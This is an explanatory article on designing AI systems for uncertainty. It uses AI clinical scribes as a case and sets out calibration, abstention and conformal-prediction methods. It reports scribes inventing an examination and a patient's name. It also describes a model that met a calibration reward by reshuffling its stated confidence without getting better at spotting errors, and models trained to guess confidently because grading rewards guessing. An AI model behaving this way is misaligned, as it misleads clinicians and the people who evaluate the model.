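# Designing for uncertainty in AI systems: confidence cues, stated limits and safety cases

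## What it means to design for a system that may be wrong

Most software gives the same answer each time a user asks it the same thing. Products built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, often give different answers, and they can be wrong with no hint of the error in the wording. Designing for uncertainty means building a product on the assumption that both will happen. Designers tell users how far to trust an output, and they build checks into the surrounding work to catch errors before they do harm.

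A useful example is an AI scribe, or ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Some scribes also write referral letters, suggest clinical codes or fill in fields of the health record, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which advises hospitals and general practices on adopting them.

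In the preprint *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. One product's note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The product had rewritten the patient's own account as examination findings, inventing only the claim that a clinician had looked at the rash.

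No real patient took part in the study, and the sentence never entered anyone's record. In ordinary use, the draft would appear on the clinician's screen. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician accountable for the note and requires them to check every draft and correct any errors before it enters the record. If the clinician misses the sentence, it enters the record on their authority, and a later reader will assume a colleague observed what it describes. The same guidance allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Once they are deleted, nobody can compare the sentence with the call.

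### Why the output varies

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token *i* a score *z_i*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. The software then draws the next token at random, using the probabilities as weights. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, and one scores one point higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring token about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output should stop varying (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

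Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can yield different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this problem to arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order may change with the number of requests the server processes together, which varies with demand. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, names this varying load as the main cause in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same account. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because it happens identically on every identical run. The post illustrates this with a test that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics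 processor and checks that every result matches to the last bit. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a last-digit difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Model providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), so a product's behaviour can change even though its developer has altered nothing.

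One correct note from a test consultation is therefore weak evidence that the next note will be correct, even if it comes from the same recording. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that the health service's safety standards were developed around software whose logic doesn't change, and that AI products also need statistical testing and continued monitoring. This is a single author's conceptual argument, unsupported by a trial, but its premise is hard to dispute.

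Variation and error are separate problems, though. With every source of randomness removed, an AI scribe could still record an examination that never took place, and do so every time. Repeatability helps testers reproduce a fault and confirm a repair, but it doesn't affect whether what the scribe writes is true.

### Why fluency is a poor guide

The model is trained to produce likely text, which reads well and is often true, but nothing in the training guarantees that it is true. Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, explains the problem this way in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, its report on a February 2025 workshop. Clinical notes commonly contain an examination section, so the model is likely to write one whether or not anybody examined the patient. This is a plausible explanation for the sentence about the rash, but it is unconfirmed because Fox and colleagues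 studied the products only from the outside.

Other notes in their collection also contain invented details. Where the recording leaves a patient's name inaudible, one note gives the name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. An onset of "last December" becomes December 2025, a year that contradicts the patient's stated age. A person taking notes would probably have left a gap or a question mark, which would have warned the reader that something was missing, but an invented detail gives no such warning. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged an unknown instead of filling it in, so the examples show that this failure happens but not how often.

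Readers seem to take polished writing as a sign of reliability. *CURE2026* (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026), an outline for a research workshop on communicating uncertainty, cites earlier work in which convincing model-written text led people to overestimate how certain it was.

### Errors, signals and hazards

A **hallucination** is output that states something its source material or the facts do not support. For a scribe, the source is the consultation. Borderline cases are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to the scribe study, includes an instruction for automated checkers to count a detail as fabricated if it is missing from the transcript and a reader could not reasonably infer it from context. Clinicians infer constantly, so two careful reviewers can apply that test and disagree. A hallucination can also start from words that were spoken.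 In one consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb splint and immediately withdraws the idea, but the note records the splint as applied. A true statement can also lack support. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried about products that draw on a model's general knowledge instead of their approved sources.

An **omission** is relevant information that the system had but left out, including when it wrongly claims that it cannot answer. One of the scribe notes lists a prescription with no allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. Omissions are harder to review than inventions, and correcting them involves much of the work the scribe was supposed to save. A reader can see a false sentence and delete it, but a clinician has to notice that a sentence is missing and reconstruct that part of the conversation from memory, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented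 Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) observes.

A **confidence signal** is a number that estimates how likely an output is to be right. Software may compute it from the model's probabilities, or the model may state it in words. A **confidence cue** is what the user sees of that signal, such as a percentage, a label, a highlight or a hedging phrase. A good signal can be shown as a label that nobody understands, and a cue can have no signal behind it, as when every note carries the same footer warning that AI makes mistakes. Signals have two virtues that are easily confused, calibration and discrimination. A signal is calibrated when stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A clinician with a long draft and little time needs discrimination between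 its sentences, which a single score for the whole note cannot provide.

**Appropriate reliance** means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting incorrect outputs is overreliance. A clinician who distrusts and retypes every draft avoids overreliance but still doesn't rely on the system appropriately, because they discard good drafts too.

A **hazard** is a way that using the system could lead to harm. The rash sentence is an error, and the hazard it creates is that another doctor decides against seeing the patient because the record shows that somebody already has. A **control** is anything in the product or workflow that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful, such as a rule that blocks the examination section for telephone calls. Controls nearly always leave some residual risk. NHS England tells adopting organisations to keep a hazard log, which is a maintained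 list of hazards and their controls. It also tells them to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Informing the user and constraining the workflow

Telling the user that the system may be wrong is the less demanding of the two approaches. A scribe could highlight doubtful sentences, link each line to the moment in the transcript that supports it, or state its known limits. For example, NHS England mentions that a product may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. These measures leave the decision to the reader and have no effect if the reader ignores them.

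Constraining the workflow changes what can happen, however closely people read. The system can abstain when its confidence is too low, leaving a field blank or passing the case to a person. A filter can block certain content. The organisation can require human review before a note takes effect and monitor errors after release. These measures also have drawbacks. The MHRA describes an early test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidance and withholds an answer when it finds no relevant source. The tool produced no major hallucinations, but in about one answer in ten it wrongly reported that it lacked the information.

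Human review best shows how the two routes depend on each other. Review is meant to act as a constraint, since nothing enters the record until a clinician approves it, but the clinician must find the wrong line in a page of fluent, mostly correct text. If nothing points to that line, the clinician has to rely on rereading the text and remembering the consultation. Fox and colleagues therefore list what a signing clinician should check: allergies and medication, examinations that could not have taken place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis given aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. They based the list on where the products failed. Nobody has shown that clinicians who use it catch more errors, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what reviewers catch.

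A highlighted sentence is of little use to a clinician who has no time to check it, no transcript to check it against, or no easy way to correct it. NHS England asks for checking within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review, which depends on staffing and appointment lengths as much as on software.

British regulation now relies heavily on one control, review by a clinician. The MHRA's July guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), leaves some AI scribes outside medical-device regulation. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* describes these as products intended solely to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft correspondence or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England had previously advised that AI summarisation was likely to make a product a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected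 that scribes also interpret and prioritise what is said. Critics cited in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. This criticism has force because scribes make errors that matter, in about a third of notes by Fox and colleagues' strict count, and a duty to review does not give doctors the means to find them.

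Monitoring that relies on user reports has a similar weakness. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the written feedback that clinicians at a large American hospital system sent about one scribe's notes. Only 467 of 50,123 real encounters (0.93%) drew written comments. Clinicians reported wrong doses, invented conditions and statements attributed to the wrong speaker, but 415 of the 470 physicians sent no feedback. A doctor who corrects a note may see no reason to report the error, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that the notes are accurate.

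### What design guidelines have asked for

For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a project led from Microsoft, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) gathered 168 candidate design recommendations from products, articles and research and reduced them to 18. They started from the observation that AI features break the old interface design rule of consistency, because a system may respond differently to the same input after an update, or from one user to the next.

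Two of the guidelines concern the user's first encounter with a product, which should make clear what it can do and "how well the system can do what it can do". Others apply when the system is wrong or unsure. It should then be easy to correct, let the user find out why it acted as it did, and scale back the service when in doubt. The examples have lower stakes than a clinical note. One example of stating how well a system works is a music service's phrase "we think you'll like". Falling back to a human was originally a separate guideline, but the team merged it into the advice on scaling back after finding few examples of it in products.

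Forty-nine design practitioners tested the 2019 guidelines against 20 popular products. They looked for places where a product applied or violated each guideline, and judged whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. This was a reasonable test of whether designers can use the advice, but it did not measure whether people rely more appropriately on products that follow it, so it is not evidence that they do.

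Later guidance gives similar advice. Microsoft's *Human-AI interaction* series turns the guidelines into working methods, starting with the two on expectations. According to syntaxstream's summary, *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction*, Google's PAIR Guidebook and IBM's principles for generative AI also advise showing where content came from and designing for variability and imperfection. But Gajcin and colleagues found in March 2026 that the field still had no consensus on guidelines for presenting uncertainty, despite a large literature on measuring and visualising it.

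### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these methods work. Theory can establish what a confidence figure can guarantee under stated assumptions, and can rule out some guarantees for every product. Tests of models without users measure how closely a signal tracks accuracy on a particular set of questions. Controlled experiments are the strongest source on how a cue or a review step affects people's decisions, although a short study task may bear little resemblance to work in a busy clinic. Surveys and interviews record what people believe they do with AI output. Usage records show what people typed, but usually not whether they acted on the answer.

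Case reports can prove that an error reached a decision and trace how it got there, but they cannot show how often this happens. A safety case is an argument built on the other kinds of evidence. It shows which control is meant to address which hazard, and it is only as sound as the tests that support it. Trials of controls in clinical products most closely match the case of the scribe that recorded an examination that never happened. Most of the worked safety cases also come from health care, because NHS standards require them. Designers in other fields will find the method easier to reuse than the risk ratings.

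## What theory says a confidence figure can promise

A confidence figure of 80% can be tested only over many answers, by checking how often answers given that figure are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 80% was accurate. Theoretical guarantees therefore apply to long runs of cases, and each depends on an assumption about where the cases come from.

### Calibration and discrimination

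Let C be the confidence that a system attaches to an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence value c that it uses,

Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

Real systems miss this target, and the usual measure of the miss is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

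ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. The Brier score does without bins and compares each answer's confidence c_i with its outcome z_i:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Lower is better for both. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

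AUROC = Pr(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ Pr(C_right = C_wrong)

A value of 0.5 means the signal ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A says 80% every time. System B says 95% on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 are right. Since 76 out of 80 is 95% and 4 out of 20 is 20%, both systems have zero calibration error. Their Brier scores differ:

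A: (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16

B: (76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.07

A's AUROC is 0.5 and B's is 0.875. If a clinic has time to review 20 answers, it can use B's figures to choose them. Those 20 answers contain 16 of the 20 errors, leaving 4 among the 80 unreviewed answers. A's figures give no reason to pick one answer over another, so the clinic would have to choose 20 at random, which would contain 4 errors on average and leave 16 unreviewed.

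Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found something close to system A in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for right answers minus a Brier penalty. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

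ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. This figure can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated, because overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones.

Designers also need to know what event the percentage refers to. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the confidence a model gives before working on a question from the confidence it gives after answering. If a non-deterministic system gets a question right on seven attempts in ten, 70% is the right figure before an attempt. Afterwards, a good figure would be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Software that decides at the outset whether to send a question to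 a person needs the earlier estimate, while a clinician reading a finished draft needs the later one.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has probability p of being right and the system reports c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

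The system's report does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is zero only when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty. If p is 0.8, an honest report of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16, while a report of either 100% or 60% has one of 0.20.

Without the square, the score would no longer favor honest confidence figures. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a model that is right 80% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% confidence, but only 0.20 for claiming certainty. Training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

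ECE isn't proper either. System B could report 80% on all 100 answers, no longer distinguish the 20 doubtful ones, and still have zero calibration error. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.07 to 0.16. But a good Brier score doesn't guarantee good answers. Finlay and colleagues reward accuracy separately in training because a model can score well on calibration by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

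ECE can also change with the number of bins, even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system reports 62% confidence on 50 answers, of which 36 are right, and 68% on another 50, of which 29 are right. Its confidence is ten points too low on the first group and ten points too high on the second. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall in the 60–70% bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

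Narrow bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can make a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a bin holds five answers at 80% confidence, such a system will get exactly four of them right only about 41% of the time. Any other result counts as a gap, and the expected gap in that bin is about 0.13. Because the formula uses absolute values, chance gaps in different bins never cancel.

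ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, make the Brier score their main measure for these reasons. They also report ECE with ten bins, warn that the result depends on that choice, and add a smoothed version that has no bin edges. Anyone comparing two vendors' calibration errors should ask for the number of bins and the number of test cases before reading anything into the difference.

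### When an answer is worth the risk

A calibrated probability can settle whether a system should answer or decline, once somebody has decided what an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

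The system should answer only when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the system's confidence must exceed t. If a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold t is L/(1 + L).

Applied to systems A and B, each following the rule that gives it the best score over 100 questions, the results are:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Threshold | System A | System B |
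|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Answers 100, scores 80 | Answers 100, scores 80 |
| 1 | 50% | Answers 100, scores 60 | Answers 80, scores 72 |
| 3 | 75% | Answers 100, scores 20 | Answers 80, scores 64 |
| 9 | 90% | Answers none, scores 0 | Answers 80, scores 40 |

If errors carry no penalty, B gains nothing from being able to pick out its doubtful answers. With a penalty of nine points per error, A is useless, but B can still answer most questions.

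The rule assumes that declining carries no penalty, which is rarely true when a person has to take over. If declining loses k points, answering gives a higher expected score when p > (L − k)/(1 + L). With L at 9 and k at 1, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%. The rule also assumes that the confidence figure is accurate. A system that reports 92% confidence but is right 70% of the time would clear the 90% threshold and lose two points per answer on average.

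### Why training and grading lead to guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this kind of scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models so rarely decline to answer. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

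Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. They assume that every statement in that text is true and show that the model will still generate false ones. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid. Half the items in the sorting test are true statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

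error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the gap between the share of the model's own output that passes the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the sorting test, which are accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts it writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If a calibrated model rejects true statements, it still writes text from below the threshold about as often as such text occurs in training. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so if true statements are few compared with errors, most of the model's output from below the threshold must be false.

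Birthdays fit these conditions because each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and no pattern links a name to a date. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Their proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved a version without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

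The theorem's δ concerns the probabilities that the model gives to whole texts, at a single threshold, not the calibration of a percentage on a screen. A chatbot that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others would never hallucinate. It would have a large δ but could still attach perfectly calibrated percentages to its answers. Kalai and colleagues use such a chatbot to reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

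The rest of the explanation concerns what happens after pretraining, when developers adjust a model and judge it by benchmark scores. Right-or-wrong grading sets t at zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

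*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) shows how the scoring rule affects rankings. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, averaging −0.05 points a question against −0.56 for o4-mini.

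They propose printing the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.) They tested this on four leading models, using a check in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of one point, every model scored higher with the check than without it, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

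Later papers extend the argument and identify its limits. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model that lacks the fact and a model rewarded for guessing, but don't separate them by experiment. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds another incentive. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

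Arithmetic shows that accuracy scoring favours guessing, but a survey of benchmarks and a test of one remedy can't establish whether this is the main reason current models state guesses confidently. The theory of one-off facts also doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing references. Publications usually appear in many places, so under this theory models should seldom get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

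The argument applies in part to an AI scribe. Rare facts in the training text cannot explain an invented physical examination, because everything relevant was in the recording. The incentive argument is easier to apply. A developer who grades draft notes on completeness, and gives no credit for marking missing information, rewards the scribe for filling in sections. Giving a model access to documents doesn't remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

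### Noisy input and missing knowledge

A confidence of 60% can mean that the input does not determine the answer, or that it does but the model lacks the knowledge to work it out. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. When a patient's name is inaudible on the recording, as in the note that rendered one as "Gemzar", the uncertainty is aleatoric. A larger model would have no more information about the name, so the useful responses are a better microphone or a request to repeat it. If the clinician clearly names a drug that reached the market after the model's training ended, the uncertainty is epistemic, and an up-to-date drug list could supply the missing knowledge.

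Ambiguous questions can also be grouped with noisy input. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their framework leaves out such cases because the prompt doesn't show which kind the user meant.

Michael and colleagues built a test in which the amount of noise is known. A model receives a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and reports its confidence that the guess is within a given number of years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and the reasoning models succeeded 54.2% of the time. Nearly all of their failures were due to the unpredictability of death, so more knowledge could have raised their success rate by less than three percentage points.

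Most products can't make this separation, because nobody knows the best achievable score for a clinical conversation. Asking the model the same question several times catches only some errors. It exposed a guess when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. But when Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so two matching wrong answers would pass a consistency check. The model had difficulty because it reads text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count, and not because of noise or an obscure fact.

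Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what information the product can access. Software that has only the audio must treat an inaudible name as irreducible noise, but it could simply look the name up if it had access to the appointment list.

### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

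coverage = share of cases with C ≥ τ

selective risk = share of wrong answers among those cases

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, also lowers risk. System B can answer everything with a 20% error rate or 80% of cases with a 5% error rate, while System A can only answer everything or nothing. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition in 1970.

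Selective prediction needs discrimination but not calibration. If B reported 60% and 10% where it now reports 95% and 20%, the figures would be badly wrong, but the same 20 cases would still go for review. Calibration is necessary when designers set the threshold from costs, as in the table above, without first measuring the error rate on real cases.

A team can choose a confidence threshold by collecting cases with known answers, trying several thresholds and keeping one with an acceptable error rate. If the sample is small, the true error rate may be much higher than the measured one. For example, four errors in 80 answers is 5%, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 11%. Picking the best of many thresholds also tends to make the measured error rate too low, so the team should confirm its choice on fresh cases.

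The remaining errors may also be unevenly spread. An average error rate of 5% across a hospital could be 3% in most clinics and much higher in one where patients speak through interpreters. Abstention also discards some correct answers. Four of B's 20 low-confidence answers were right, and if nobody handles the cases the system declines, those four become omissions.

### Sets with a coverage guarantee

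Conformal prediction lets a system answer with a set of candidates rather than a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

For example, a scribe might suggest a clinical code for each consultation. The team gathers n past consultations with known correct codes and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct code. It sorts the scores from low to high and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. For a new consultation, the system lists every code whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

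With 99 past consultations and α at 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every code to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%, and the length of the list serves as the confidence cue. The clinician sees one code when the model gives it 97%, and two when the model gives them 70% and 20%.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new consultation is the same sort of case as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the correct code is on the list. The guarantee holds however accurate or well calibrated the model is, but a poor model produces longer lists.

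The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a system could include the right code for 95% of routine consultations and only half of the rarest tenth, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also does not apply separately to lists with only one code. If a designer lets the software file a code automatically whenever it is the only one listed, those codes may be right less than 90% of the time.

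Conformal methods are harder to apply to free text because nobody can list and score every possible clinical note. For text, they therefore tend to control something simpler, such as when the model should abstain.

### When the cases change

Conformal prediction assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Selective prediction makes nearly the same assumption when it applies a measured error rate to new cases, and so does any claim that a calibrated system will stay calibrated. The assumption often fails in clinics, for example when a product tested in general practice moves to a hospital ward, when winter brings different illnesses, or when a provider replaces the model without changing its name.

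The mildest change affects only how many cases fall at each confidence level. If the share of doubtful cases in system B rose from a fifth to half, the answers it gave with 95% confidence would still be right 95% of the time. The reviewers would still notice the change, because they would receive 50 of every 100 cases instead of 20.

A shift in difficulty does more harm when the confidence figure doesn't change with it. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence on every case, and is right on 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated. If hard cases rise to four in five, its accuracy falls to 74%, but it still reports 80%. Michael and colleagues found this pattern in the 11 models they studied, which were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. A calibration result for such a model applies only to the mix of cases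 used to measure it.

In the worst case, the confidence signal stops tracking accuracy. Answers marked 95% might be right only 80% of the time for speakers with an unfamiliar accent. The error rate among unreviewed answers would then rise from 5% to 20%, while the same share of answers skipped review. Similarly, if the correct code now scores above the cutoff for a conformal set in a quarter of cases, the sets include it only 75% of the time instead of the nominal 90%, and the lists on the screen look no different.

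Recalibrating on recent local cases restores the guarantees until the next change, provided that somebody knows the right answers for those cases. Reviewing only the answers that the system flags is not enough, because the new errors are among the unflagged ones. The team also has to check a random sample of high-confidence answers that is large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. In a sample of 40, an error rate of 5% produces two mistakes on average and a rate of 10% produces four, and chance variation can easily hide that difference.

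## How well current models know when they are wrong

A language model doesn't automatically attach a confidence figure to its answer. Developers get one by reading the probabilities the model gave to its words, asking it how sure it is, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or training it to report its confidence. These methods measure different things, so they can give different figures for the same answer.

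### Token probabilities

Software can record the probability of each token that the model chose and multiply these probabilities together. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.68. Long answers score lower simply because they have more tokens, so developers often use perplexity, which averages over the L tokens in the answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p_l)

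Here p_l is the probability of token l. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every chosen token a probability of 1, and it rises as the model assigns them lower probabilities. The three-token answer has a perplexity of about 1.13.

This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. But many commercial providers don't release them, and Michael and colleagues could get only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-4o.

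Token probabilities also measure how likely the wording is, not whether it is true. If a correct answer can be worded in twenty ways, the model may give each one a low probability. It may give a stock phrase such as "chest clear" a high probability even when the phrase is false.

### Asking the model

A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. Michael and colleagues compared stated percentages with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that the percentages usually had slightly lower calibration error. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the models wrote out their reasoning first, which inflates the token probability of the final answer.

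The percentage is generated text, so it can change with the wording of the prompt. Models also round their percentages, as people do. In the same study, models without special training in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases.

A variant shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

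The result can take any value between 0 and 1, but the developer again needs access to token probabilities.

### Agreement between several answers

Software can estimate a model's confidence by sending it the same question repeatedly and counting how often the most common answer appears. If seven answers in ten agree, the estimate is 70%. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text needs another step because ten correct sentences may all be worded differently.

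Semantic entropy, a method from Kuhn and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, and the software puts those that do in the same group. In its simplest form, it then computes

H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

where q_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a scribe produces ten drafts of a sentence about a drug. Seven give the dose as 5 mg in various phrasings, two give 10 mg, and one records no dose. The entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten meant the same thing. Without grouping, ten differently worded sentences would score 2.30 even if they all gave the same dose.

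Generating ten drafts takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them takes more. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it can't detect an error that appears in every draft. The model that groups the answers can also make mistakes, such as treating "5 mg" and "5 mg twice daily" as equivalent.

### Training a model to report confidence

Developers can also reward a model during training for reporting its confidence honestly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model that reported confidence c a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. Wang and colleagues used the same reward in the experiment described earlier. As with the Brier score, the model earns the most on average when c equals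 p, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then p², so it also gains by being right more often.

The developer needs to be able to alter the model, and needs thousands of questions whose answers software can check.

| Signal | Cost per answer | What the developer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the probabilities | Rewards likely wording, true or not |
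| Asking the model | A few tokens | Any model | Rounded and often too high |
| Agreement between answers | Several full answers and a comparison | Any model whose output varies | Misses errors that recur every time |
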